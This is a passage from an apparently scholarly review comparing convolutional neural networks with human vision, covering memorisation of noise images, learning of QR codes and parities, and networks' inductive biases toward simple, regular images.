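The calculation in the table leaves out most of the task, so it doesn't show that a memory champion could learn the labels in a day. A contestant recalls digits in the order in which they appeared, whereas someone who has learned the noise images must label them in any order, and so has to remember which image each label belongs to. A code that distinguishes 50,000 images needs at least 15.6 bits per image. Memorising such a code along with each label would bring the total to about 947,000 bits, or 26 hours at 10 bits per second. Even this assumes that the person can read the code off the image at a glance, which is harder than recognising a digit because a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels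 in three colours consists of 3,072 unrelated numbers.

The contestants are also among the best in the world, keep up these rates for minutes at most, and need to remember the material only briefly. The rates are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. They cannot show how many noise images an ordinary person could learn, or whether people fail because the images are noise or because there are too many.

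People are unlikely to fail for lack of storage space. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses could hold at most about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, three billion times the information in the labels. They consider this a vast overestimate, but even a small fraction of it would be enough. The tighter limit is the rate at which people take in information. By their calculation, a person who took in 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. If human capacity is the limit, as Tsvetkov and colleagues suggest, it limits learning rather than storage. Internal noise is a reasonable imitation of such a limit, since it restricts how much information passes through a network each time it is shown an image.

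There is one report of a person who memorised noise images in detail. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images of apparently random dots, one for each eye, and a figure appears in depth when the viewer combines them. This person could reportedly combine two images of 100 by 100 dots seen on different days, after looking at each for two minutes. If each dot was black or white, that is 10,000 bits in 120 seconds, or 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the claim because the remembered image would have to re-enter processing at the early stage of the visual cortex where the brain merges signals from the two eyes, and no supporting studies have followed.

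### Exposure, practice and experience

Comparisons between people and machines often go wrong because the two do not get the same chance to succeed. *The Notorious Difficulty of Comparing Human and Machine Perception* (Borowski, Funke and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. Earlier studies found that CNNs struggled to judge whether an image contained two identical shapes, and one group suggested that networks without feedback connections would have difficulty learning such tasks. Borowski and colleagues trained a larger network without feedback connections, and it scored above 90% on all 23 test problems. Another group cut photographs into ever smaller pieces and found that human recognition dropped suddenly at a certain point but machine recognition did not. However, they had tested the machines on pieces selected for people. When Borowski and colleagues let a network select its own pieces,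 it showed a similar drop.

In the comparison on noise, people are the ones who may have had too little training. The curve that Attri and Guth fitted to their results gives an idea of how much a CNN receives. To reach 95% training accuracy on n noise images, their network needed about

29.4 + 75,000/n

passes through the set. For 50,000 images this is about 31 passes, or 1.5 million presentations. A person who looked at one image per second for eight hours a day would need 54 days to see as many. The formula also has a less obvious consequence for experiments with few patterns. For 3,125 images, the smallest set they used, it gives about 53 passes, so the network needed to see each image more often when there were fewer of them. A person who sees each of a few patterns only a handful of times has had less practice per pattern than the network. The exact numbers depend on the network and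 its training settings, but a fair test would need to give people many exposures or stop the network's training early.

With more practice, people do learn patterns made from noise. Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) trained people to identify unfamiliar patterns, including textures made by filtering random noise. Performance rose by up to 400% over several days. In later work by Gold, Sekuler and Bennett, practice lowered the threshold (how strong a pattern must be for people to identify it reliably) by up to a factor of 14.

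These experiments also measured internal noise, by showing people the same stimuli twice in each session, with the same random specks partly hiding the pattern. Someone with no internal noise would give the same answer both times, so inconsistency between the two answers measures that noise. Gold and colleagues found that consistency did not change with training. Their subjects improved by picking up more of the useful information in the patterns, while their internal noise stayed the same.

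This resembles the result for networks with internal noise, which failed on 50,000 noise images but learned something when the set was small enough. People, whose neurons are also noisy, can likewise learn some noise-based patterns. But the comparison is limited, because filtering leaves soft blotches in which neighbouring pixels are similar, so a texture may offer people something like a shape to recognise. Such a study also uses far fewer textures than CIFAR-10 has images, and gives each texture its own name, whereas a category in the networks' task contains up to 5,000 unrelated images. Still, saying that people cannot learn noise is too strong, since they can learn a little of it slowly.

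People's lifelong experience of looking at objects, which the networks lacked, may explain part of the difference. But Zheng and Meister argue that the visual system gains very little information from exposure to scenes. In their example, kittens raised among vertical stripes saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the full 360, so even if their brains adapted perfectly, they acquired only log₂(360/40) ≈ 3 bits. The statistics of scenes are much the same everywhere in the field of view, so the brain, like a CNN with its shared weights, doesn't need to learn them separately for each position.

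But a few bits can matter a great deal if they change how the whole visual system processes what it sees, and the estimate covers only scene statistics, not what people learn about particular objects. There is also some evidence from models that visual experience can itself impose limits. *Human-like capacity limits in working memory models result from naturalistic sensory constraints* describes networks that had to remember visual stimuli briefly. Pretraining the sensory part of the network on natural images was enough to produce human-like limits, without any special restriction on memory. This result concerns short-term memory, not the gradual learning of categories, so it bears on the noise experiments only indirectly. But it suggests a useful comparison with a CNN that is first trained on photographs and then has to learn noise images without changing its early layers.

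### The dispute over CNNs as models of human vision

Both noise studies come from a group of psychologists who doubt that current networks see as people do. The group set out its general case in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022). According to Bowers and colleagues, networks are highly regarded as models of vision mostly because of three findings: they classify photographs more accurately than any other model, best predict which objects people misidentify, and best predict brain responses to images.

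Bowers and colleagues object that a successful prediction does not show which image features produced it. If grass predicts both the label "cow" and some of the brain's response to pictures of cows, a network that relies on grass will predict the brain's response fairly well. They prefer to judge networks by controlled experiments that vary one feature at a time, as psychologists do with people, and they maintain that networks explain almost none of the results of such experiments. The noise studies fit this approach because they use random patterns, on which CNNs and people perform differently, instead of photographs, on which both can do well.

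*Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) offers a different defence of using networks. It argues that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about vision, so a failed experiment counts against the particular network and not against networks in general. Researchers can then build and test another with different connections, training or images. For example, Tsvetkov and colleagues found a discrepancy between CNNs and people, and removed much of it by adding internal noise to the networks.

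This defence is weak because a language cannot be wrong. If researchers can always add a mechanism after a failure, no failure can count against the overall approach, so each repaired network needs to succeed at something it was not designed to do. The networks with internal noise were tested in this way on the distorted photographs, and mostly failed. A critic who rejects all networks because of one kind of CNN makes the opposite mistake. The two camps may be closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, a reply to their commentators, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues accept that deep networks will have an important role in modelling vision. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) value networks highly as scientific tools but consider them promising, not yet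 adequate, as models of how people recognise objects.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a network's strange mistakes prove. Adversarial images are designed to make a network give an absurd answer, which at first sight no person would give. Some psychologists nevertheless reported that people can often guess the network's answer. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, and the agreement varied with the choice of images and the design of the experiment. Conclusions from noise images could be just as sensitive to the number of patterns, the number of exposures and the instructions.

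A network's success can also be misleading. Borowski and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, a distinction that seems important in human vision. The network did well, even on many variations it had not seen in training, but it failed when the lines had a different colour or thickness, which suggests that it had not learned what a closed outline is. A second network could only add up evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so it could not follow an outline around. It still got close to 90% right by using local cues such as the edges near the loose ends of an open line. Similarly, the CNNs with internal noise and people both fail on large sets of random patterns, but may do so for different reasons.

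## Networks trained on QR codes

No rule links noise images to random labels, so a network can only memorise the pairings. A QR code looks like noise to most people, but a published standard fixes the place and meaning of every square in it. Researchers can therefore use QR codes to test whether CNNs can learn regularities that people do not see.

### The structure of a QR code

The Japanese company Denso Wave invented the QR code in 1994 to label car parts. It is a grid of black and white squares, called modules, in which black stands for 1 and white for 0. The smallest size has 21 by 21 modules and the largest 177 by 177. Three corners contain position markers, which are nested squares seven modules wide. A scanner uses them to find the code and work out its size and orientation.

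Most of the other modules hold data. The smallest size holds 26 bytes. At the lowest level of error correction, 19 of these hold the message and its type and length, which is just enough for "www.wikipedia.org". The other seven are check bytes, which let a scanner repair up to two damaged bytes. At the highest level, a scanner can repair about 30% of the bytes.

The encoder calculates the check bytes using Reed–Solomon coding. It treats the message bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial, divides this by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder as the check bytes. Each check bit is the parity of a fixed set of message bits, typically about half of them. It is 1 if an odd number of the bits in that set are 1, and 0 otherwise.

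Finally, the encoder inverts some of the data modules according to a mask, a regular pattern such as every second row. It chooses from eight masks to break up large blank areas and accidental copies of the position markers. Because of the mask, the same letter in the same place can look different in two codes. A short format field near the position markers records which mask the encoder used.

A patient person with a copy of the standard could decode a QR code by hand, but nobody is likely to read one at a glance.

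### Approved or invalid

Leygonie, Lobry and Wendling (2023), in *Apprentissage profond pour la classification de QR Codes bruités* ("deep learning for the classification of noisy QR codes"), tested how well a CNN classifies images without visible objects. They generated QR codes containing the kind of information found in the European Covid health pass. Each code held a made-up name, a date of birth and either "approuvé" (approved) or "invalide" (invalid). The network had to tell which word each code contained, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

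The researchers used 15,840 QR codes to train ResNet18, an 18-layer CNN, setting aside a fifth of them to monitor its progress. Many of the codes had simulated damage, such as spreading ink, warped paper, poor lighting or flipped pixels (black turned white or the reverse). They then compared the network with pyzbar, a standard decoding program, on sets of 2,000 new codes. Pyzbar's answer counted as correct if the decoded text contained the right word.

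| Damage | Network | Standard decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading ink | 99.5% | 63.5% |
| Warped paper | 99.35% | 54.3% |
| Poor lighting | 99.35% | 97.5% |

The decoder performed worst on flipped pixels, and could not read any codes once 6% of the pixels were flipped. Leygonie and colleagues attribute this to damage to the position markers, which the decoder needs to start. But scattered errors probably also overwhelmed the error correction. Each pixel was one module, and a byte is correct only if all eight of its bits are. With 6% of the bits flipped, only about 61% of bytes (0.94⁸) are correct, and the other 39% are more than even the highest error-correction level can repair.

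The network could tolerate more damage because it didn't need intact bytes. In standard character codes, the first seven letters of "approuvé" and "invalide" differ in 17 of their 56 bits. If the mask were known, a majority vote of the 17 corresponding modules would be right 99.7% of the time with 20% of the pixels flipped, and 80% of the time with 40% flipped. The masks complicate this only a little, because in codes of the same size and layout, two words and eight masks produce just 16 patterns in those modules, and the network could learn to recognise each of them. Leygonie and colleagues do not discuss masks or test whether the network worked this way.

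Their other results fit this explanation. When they put the word after the names, which vary in length, the word no longer had a fixed place in the code, and the network did worse. They conclude that a CNN can be useful for such abstract images as long as the relevant information is always in the same place. They got similar results with web addresses for Facebook and Twitter accounts.

The network's accuracy was close to chance when half or more of the pixels were flipped. This is unavoidable at 50%, where the image is random, but at 100% the code is a perfect negative and no information is missing. The network had trained on codes with at most 40% of their pixels flipped, and what it learned did not generalize to negatives.

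The comparison with the decoder was also uneven. The network chose between two words after training on the same kinds of damage, whereas the decoder had to recover the text with no prior information about it or the damage. Leygonie and colleagues add that smartphones may do better than pyzbar because they usually clean up an image before decoding it.

A CNN did less well in *Image-Based Malware Classification Using QR and Aztec Codes* (2024), which used QR codes to represent 50 measured features of computer programs. The network had to tell harmless programs from several families of malicious ones, and it classified 82.71% of the test codes correctly. Shrinking the images from 395 to 128 pixels a side left only about 1.6 pixels per module, which may have reduced accuracy.

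### Three tasks on a small grid

"Learning QR codes" can mean memorising which class each code belongs to, reading one bit at a fixed position, or computing a label from the parity of many bits. Grids of nine squares are enough to show the difference. In the table, each grid is written row by row, with 1 for black.

| Grid | Label from a coin toss | Label from the middle square | Label from the parity of all nine squares |
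|---|---|---|---|
| 101 / 010 / 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 / 010 / 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 / 000 / 110 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 / 101 / 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 / 011 / 000 (new) | cannot be predicted | 1 | 0 |

With coin-toss labels, the learner has to memorise that the first grid goes with 0 and the third with 1, which doesn't help it label the new grid. CNNs can presumably memorise QR codes, since they can memorise noise images. Error correction might make memorising easier by ensuring that the codes differ in many places. Before masking, the smallest QR codes for two different messages always differ in at least eight of their 26 bytes, even if the messages differ by only one letter.

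When the label is the middle square, gradient descent finds the rule quickly. To see why, write black as −1 and white as +1, and take a simple model that multiplies each square by a weight and adds up the results. If all weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average of

label × value of that square.

This average over all 512 possible grids is 1 for the middle square and 0 for the others. The first step therefore increases the middle square's weight and doesn't change the other weights.

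For parity, the label is the product of all nine squares, with black as −1, because the product is negative when the number of black squares is odd. The average above is then 0 for every square, so no single square gives a clue to the label. The first grid has five black squares, so its parity is odd, and flipping any square would make it even. Someone who knew eight of the nine squares would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the label. The simple model could not represent parity anyway, but nearly the same problem arises for larger networks that can.

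Reading a real QR code involves the second task and a little of the third. To read a message bit, a network has to combine the bit's module with the format field, because the mask may have inverted the module. This requires the parity of only a few bits. Calculating a check bit from the message is much harder, because it requires the parity of about 76 bits in the smallest code.

### Why long parities defeat gradient descent

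Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, studied parities of a hidden subset of the input bits. With d bits there are 2ᵈ possible subsets. They proved that the slope of the loss hardly depends on which subset is the right one:

variance of the slope across subsets ≤ G² / 2ᵈ,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion. The training data therefore give gradient descent almost no guidance. The result holds for any architecture, and making the network deeper or wider does not help. In an experiment with fully connected networks, they saw no progress beyond chance at around 30 bits.

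That proof leaves open whether one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, might be easy to learn. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) showed that it is hard, at least for networks with one hidden layer and the usual random starting weights. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden units to compute the parity of k bits, but the number of training steps it needs to learn anything useful grows exponentially with k. Their proof covers a simplified form of gradient descent that adds a little random noise at each step.

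The data contain enough information to solve the problem, since another method does so easily. Suppose three squares have hidden weights s₁, s₂ and s₃, each 1 if the square counts towards the parity and 0 if it doesn't. The example 110 with label 1 means that s₁ + s₂ is odd. The example 011 with label 1 means that s₂ + s₃ is odd, and 111 with label 0 means that s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third examples give s₃ = 1, so the second gives s₂ = 0, and the first then gives s₁ = 1. With d squares, a number of examples roughly proportional to d is enough.

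Getting stuck in a false minimum isn't necessarily the problem either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses a different type of network that has a downhill path out of a half-learned parity, but finds that further learning may still be quite difficult.

The network can represent the parity, but gradient descent favours other solutions so strongly that training doesn't reach it. The obstacle is therefore a preference bias rather than a restriction bias. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reports the same failure on images with parity labels.

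Networks can learn short parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits hidden among up to 30. With suitable settings, the networks learned them within 100,000 steps, usually after a long period with no visible improvement. The number of steps grew steeply with the number of bits in the parity. Barak and colleagues also found that the slope of the loss contained a faint signal about the relevant bits, which training gradually amplified. Training was not a blind search, because a blind search would sometimes succeed early by luck, and no run finished far ahead of the rest.

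Convolution helps if the relevant bits are close together. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) labelled strips of handwritten digits by the parity of the middle three. Their CNN, whose filters were wide enough to cover three digits, did well at every strip length tested, while a fully connected network fell to chance at 19 digits. A network with local filters but no weight sharing did even better than the CNN, so the advantage came from locality. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits instead, the fully connected network did better on short strips and every network did poorly on long ones. The parities in a QR code's check bytes involve bits from all over the message, so locality would help little with them.

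### Codes that networks produce

Training can also produce a code that suits a CNN. In *Learnable Visual Markers*, Grinchuk, Lebedev and Lempitsky (2016) trained two networks together. The first turned a string of bits into a small colour image, and the second, a CNN, had to recover the bits. A program between them blurred, tilted and recoloured the image and placed it on a background, to imitate printing and photographing it. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the number of wrong bits.

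Many of the markers had a lattice-like texture, although the researchers had not specified one. Grinchuk and colleagues suggest that such lattices are the most efficient way to store information for a CNN to read. In the simplest version, the first network had only one layer, so each bit added or subtracted its own pattern across the whole image. This spread the evidence for each bit over many pixels, and the CNN could add it up without computing a long parity.

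When Grinchuk and colleagues replaced the first network with a standard QR encoder, the same type of CNN had a recognition rate of only 85%. If this is the share of bits it read correctly, as in their other measurements, each bit conveyed only about 0.39 bits of information. They suspect the CNN could not undo the combination of error-correction coding and image distortion. The masks may have contributed, because the CNN had to identify the mask from a blurred image before it could interpret the modules. The task was hard for conventional programs too, as standard QR decoders could not read the images at all at the usual level of blur.

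### What the tasks could reveal about human-like biases

A search found no experiments that gave people and CNNs the same QR codes, so any comparison between them has to rest on what each task requires.

Success at memorising QR codes would add little to the results with noise images, which a network can fit whatever its preferences.

A network that learns to read a bit at a fixed place in a QR code can use a cue that has nothing to do with objects. People could use this cue too if someone pointed out the right module (one of the small squares that make up the code), and they might eventually find it themselves. If they needed many more examples than a CNN, their inductive biases would differ from the CNN's. But this would not show that the CNN lacks a preference for shape, because the outlines in a QR code do not predict the label. The same objection applies to Leygonie and colleagues' results.

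Long parities are more informative about CNNs because CNNs fail to learn them. A network that can memorise almost any set of labels can still have a strong bias against a simple rule. This bias comes from gradient descent and affects networks with and without convolution, so it is not specifically human-like. People would probably also fail to discover the parity of 30 scattered squares from examples alone, but once told the rule, they could apply it by counting.

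## Networks learn regular images before noise

The strongest reply to the argument from noise is that CNNs may prefer some kinds of image even though they can fit noise. Such a preference should show up in how quickly a network learns and how many examples it needs, but not in its final training accuracy, which reaches 100% either way.

### Shared patterns before exceptions

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* tested whether networks learn real categories the same way they memorise noise. Arpit and colleagues compared networks trained on correctly labelled ordinary images, on ordinary images with random labels, and on Gaussian noise images. They used a small CNN for CIFAR-10 and fully connected networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

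A learner that memorises images one by one should find them all about equally hard. The researchers therefore trained a fully connected network for a single pass through the data, repeated this 100 times with different starting weights, and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 images. With true labels, it classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. With noise images, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. (If the network had a 20% chance of classifying each image correctly, about 95% of the images would be classified correctly in 12 to 28 of the 100 runs.) Images with random labels differed by more than chance, so the network was probably using patterns that several of them shared.

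Another measurement was how much a small change to one training image would affect the loss later in training. Only a minority of images had a large effect when the data were handwritten digits with true labels, but nearly all did when the data were random, as expected if the network had to store each image separately.

The clearest evidence comes from training sets in which between 20% and 80% of the labels were random. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. So the network first learned the patterns that correctly labelled images share, and learned the exceptions later.

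Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the learned rule was at each stage. They counted how many images outside the training set the network would put in a different category if each pixel changed by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change far too small to see. A high count means that many boundaries between categories pass close to the images. The count rose during training and was much higher for networks trained on noise images or random labels. In the mixed sets, it rose steeply when the network moved on to learning the wrong labels.

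Networks may learn shared patterns first because early training changes the weights of those patterns most. In the linear model used above for QR codes, the first training step changes a cue's weight in proportion to the average of the label times the cue's value. If 1,000 images are labelled +1 or −1, and a cue matches the label in 900 of them and has the opposite sign in the other 100, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A speckle with a value of 1 in one image and 0 in the rest gives an average of at most 0.001. The first step changes the shared cue's weight at least 800 times as much as the speckle's. The model needs many more steps to correct the 100 exceptions using speckles.

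Zhang and colleagues had found that regularisation did little to stop networks from fitting random labels. Arpit and colleagues looked for methods that slow memorisation without lowering accuracy on new photographs. The most effective was dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. It worked best together with adversarial training, in which the network also trains on adversarial images. Tsvetkov and colleagues dispute Arpit and colleagues' result for internal noise. Dropout may work for the same reason as internal noise, which is that a network can spread the evidence for a shared pattern over many units.

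As the training set grew, a fully connected network also needed many more passes to reach 100% training accuracy on noise images. The increase was much smaller for real digits. Attri and Guth found the opposite trend for noise with a CNN, but they counted passes only up to 95% accuracy, and the last few images may be the slowest to learn.

These results are evidence against the claim that networks treat all data alike. They are weaker evidence about convolution, because fully connected networks also learned shared patterns first. A shared pattern can be a background colour rather than a shape, and simple cues can keep a network from learning better ones.

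### An untrained network that favours photographs

*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) introduced a way to study the inductive biases of a convolutional network that has not been trained on a collection of photographs. The network produces an image instead of classifying one.

1. Choose a single target image.
2. Give a CNN random weights and feed it a fixed grid of random numbers. Its output is an image of the same size as the target, and is meaningless at first.
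3. Calculate the loss by subtracting each pixel of the target from the corresponding pixel of the output, squaring the differences and adding them up.
4. Use gradient descent to change the weights so that the loss falls, and repeat.

The network had about two million weights and could eventually reproduce almost any image. The researchers compared four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The loss fell much faster for the photograph, with or without added noise, than for the shuffled pixels or pure noise. Shuffling leaves every colour in the image unchanged, so the difference must come from the arrangement of the pixels.

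This preference makes it possible to remove noise without a training set. If the target is a photograph covered in speckle, the network reproduces the photograph first and the speckle later. Stopping in between gives a cleaner image than the target. Ulyanov and colleagues tried this on nine colour images in which the pixel values had random errors with a standard deviation of 25, on a scale of 0 to 255. They scored the results in decibels:

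score = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel error).

An untreated image scores about 20.2. The network's output scored 29.22 after 1,800 steps, and 31.00 when the researchers averaged outputs from late steps and from two separate runs. A score of 31.00 corresponds to a typical error of about 7. Two established methods that also need no training set scored 30.26 and 31.42.

When the target was a picture damaged by JPEG compression, the network's output looked clean after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps the network had reproduced the damage too.

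The network can also fill in missing parts of an image. Ulyanov and colleagues deleted half the pixels of a picture at random and left them out of the loss. The loss therefore didn't constrain the missing values, which depended on the network's inductive bias. The results were better than another method's on all 11 test pictures.

The researchers connect these results with weight sharing. The same filters produce every part of the output, so patches in different places tend to resemble one another. When the researchers cut a large hole in a picture, the network filled it with textures from the surrounding area. They did not expect it to restore a missing face, since an untrained network contains no information about faces.

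This finding doesn't contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, whose CNN began to fit noise images sooner than photographs with random labels, because the two networks had different tasks. A network that produces an image has to get every pixel right, and in noise the value of one pixel can't be predicted from the others. A classifier only has to label each image, which is easier with noise images because they are far apart from one another. *Deep Image Prior* is therefore direct evidence about which images a convolutional network produces easily, but only indirect evidence about which cues a classifier uses.

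### How many examples a network needs

Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared how many examples CNNs, locally connected networks and fully connected networks need to learn the same function. Locally connected networks have small filters like a CNN but separate weights at each position, so including them let Wang and Wu separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing.

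The input is a list of 4d random numbers, and the training outputs contain some random error. For eight numbers (d = 2), the function is

½ (x₁² − x₂² + x₃² − x₄²)(x₅² − x₆² + x₇² − x₈²).

To compute it, a network has to square the numbers, subtract within each neighbouring pair, add up the differences in each half of the list and multiply the two totals. Longer lists follow the same pattern, with 1/d in place of ½. Wang and Wu also cap the result to prevent extremely large values.

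The table gives the growth rates they proved, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The last column shows the effect of doubling the list from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers.

| Network | Local filters | Shared weights | Examples needed | Effect of doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | yes | yes | at most about (log d)² | 1.21 times as many |
| Locally connected | yes | no | about d | twice as many |
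| Fully connected | no | no | at least about d² | four times as many |

The differences come from how much each network must learn from the data. In every pair, one square counts as positive and the other as negative. A locally connected network starts with no tendency towards either order, so it must learn the order separately for each of the 2d pairs. A CNN uses the same filter for all the pairs, so it learns the order only once. Weight sharing therefore reduces the number of examples needed from about d to about (log d)².

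A fully connected network doesn't start with the pairs built in. With the usual bell-curve starting weights and ordinary gradient descent, it would learn just as well if someone mixed its inputs by rotating them, as one rotates the axes of a graph. The network has to learn the right rotation from the data, and a rotation of 4d numbers has about 8d² adjustable angles. Locality removes most of this uncertainty, which reduces the number of examples needed from about d² to about d.

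The proof covers a single function, which Wang and Wu designed to match the structure of a CNN. Its lower limits apply to networks trained by gradient descent, but its upper limits apply to the network with the lowest possible loss (including a penalty on large weights), which gradient descent may not find. The proof still agrees with the results on CIFAR-10, where the small Inception did far better on new photographs than a fully connected network of similar size.

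Wang and Wu also proved that a CNN with enough layers and filters can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Locality and weight sharing restrict what a single layer can compute, but they only make such a network favour some functions over others. The preference for nearby inputs is also weak enough that a CNN can learn some functions of distant inputs from few examples. In one experiment, a CNN learned from 400 examples to add the first and last of 4,096 numbers, while a fully connected network fitted the same examples but failed on new ones. Each layer of the CNN combined neighbouring values and shortened the list, so after six layers information from both ends had been combined.

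### The frequencies in photographs

Another way to describe the regularity of photographs is by frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe fine detail. In photographs, the power of a wave (its squared strength) falls roughly as

1 / frequencyᵅ, with α about 2,

so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. In pure noise, α is 0 and all frequencies are equally strong.

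Pirovano's doctoral thesis, *How Data Organization Shapes Neural Network Learning*, reports tests of how networks respond to different values of α. The test images had random content and equal contrast, with α ranging from 0 to 5. An untrained convolutional layer with 32 random filters had a high average output for noise and a low one for very smooth images, with the steepest fall near α = 2. VGG16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, gave a similar curve. A fully connected layer with random weights gave nearly the same output for every α. The effect therefore comes from convolution and does not require learning.

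Pirovano describes this as peak sensitivity to the statistics of natural images. The output changes fastest near α = 2 but is not highest there, and noise produced a stronger response than images with the statistics of photographs. The match with photographs could also be a coincidence, because the steepest fall was near α = 1 for one-dimensional signals and near α = 3 for three-dimensional ones. The value of 2 therefore seems to come from the two dimensions of an image, whatever the image contains.

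The sensitivity may still affect learning. Pirovano changed the balance of frequencies in CIFAR-10, where α is about 2.66, and trained a CNN on each version. Accuracy on new images peaked at 73.9% when α was 2.1, slightly above the 72.6% for the original photographs, and was lower at α = 0 (63.0%) and α = 4 (61.0%). These figures come from one network design and one set of photographs, and Pirovano notes that the pattern may not hold for others.

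A CNN's preference for low frequencies depends on its training images as well as its architecture. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) measured how strongly disturbances at different frequencies affected a network's output. In CNNs trained on ordinary photographs, the effect generally declined as the frequency rose. When the researchers removed frequencies below a cutoff from the training images, the effect was weakest near that cutoff and stronger on either side.

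Evidence of a preference for repetition is mixed. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) trained networks to detect faint patterns. With more than 100,000 training examples, an 18-layer CNN detected discs, faces and regular waves as well as is theoretically possible. Its sensitivity to certain random textures was 2.5 times lower than the theoretical maximum, and it did better on repetitive ones. But VGG16 and AlexNet detected both kinds of texture poorly.

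### A preference for simple functions

Smooth or repetitive images have shorter descriptions than noise. Several recent papers examine whether networks prefer functions with short descriptions more generally. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies of networks with random weights. Such a network usually computes a simple function, and the probability of a function can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity. This resembles the weighting P(h) in the limit on test error that Wilson cites. One study also found that changing the settings of the random weights could weaken the preference, and that networks then generalised worse.

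Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add that the favoured rule depends on the amount of data. They propose that a network behaves as if it were choosing the rule with the lowest total cost,

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained,

where N is the number of training examples. The following table uses invented costs to show what this implies. Colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, shape takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1, and a list of arbitrary marks takes 20,000 bits and leaves 0.02.

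| Training examples | Colour | Shape | List of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 1,100 | 20,020 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **2,000** | 20,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 | 101,000 | **40,000** |

Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than five. Each digit also had a colour related to the answer and a small watermark from a set of random patterns, so the networks could use the watermarks only by memorising them. The networks relied first on colour, then on shape, and finally on the watermarks, as the theory predicts.

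The theory also suggests why a network strongly biased toward simple rules can fit noise. No short rule explains random labels, so their shortest description is a long list of the labels themselves.

Researchers disagree about how much the preference explains. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that classical learning theory proves a link between the simplicity of a whole class of rules and good generalisation, while the newer accounts refer to the simplicity of individual rules and have no such proof. The limit Wilson cites does apply to individual rules, but it holds for any weighting of rules chosen in advance, including one that favours complicated rules, so it doesn't show that simplicity is the reason for good generalisation. Whether a preference for simple rules helps also depends on the task. The paper cites research suggesting that the preferences of common networks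 are nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

Vision transformers also show this preference. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They measured the preference as a network's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. After further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.59 for a 50-layer CNN and 3.18 for a vision transformer. Using a smoother activation function raised the CNN's ratio to as much as 2.42. Models with a stronger preference tended to generalise better out of distribution but were less resistant to adversarial images.

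### Are these preferences human-like?

Human vision probably shares some of these preferences. Pirovano reviews decades of research suggesting that the retina is adapted to the frequencies in natural scenes. Pirovano did not test real retinas, but a model of the retina gave the same curve as the CNNs, with its steepest fall near α = 2. That model is itself a CNN, trained to reproduce the activity of retinal cells, so the agreement may only reflect the convolution in both.

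*Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) provides more direct evidence by comparing CNNs with recordings from V2, an early area of the visual cortex. A CNN with random weights accounted for part of the brain's response to textures. Training on photographs improved the match, but adding more layers with random weights did not.

However, the argument from noise concerns shapes, objects and changes of viewpoint, and a preference for smooth, local, repeated structure suits a photograph of a lawn as well as one of a chair. Testing whether a CNN has human-like biases requires images that are equally regular but that people and networks might treat differently.

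Negative images, in which light and dark are swapped, meet this condition. A negative keeps every outline and the strength of every frequency, apart from the average brightness. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) report that people's accuracy on traffic signs drops by only about 1% when the signs are negatives. Their CNN classified 99.5% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly but only 28.3% of negative ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 79.7% to 38.7%.

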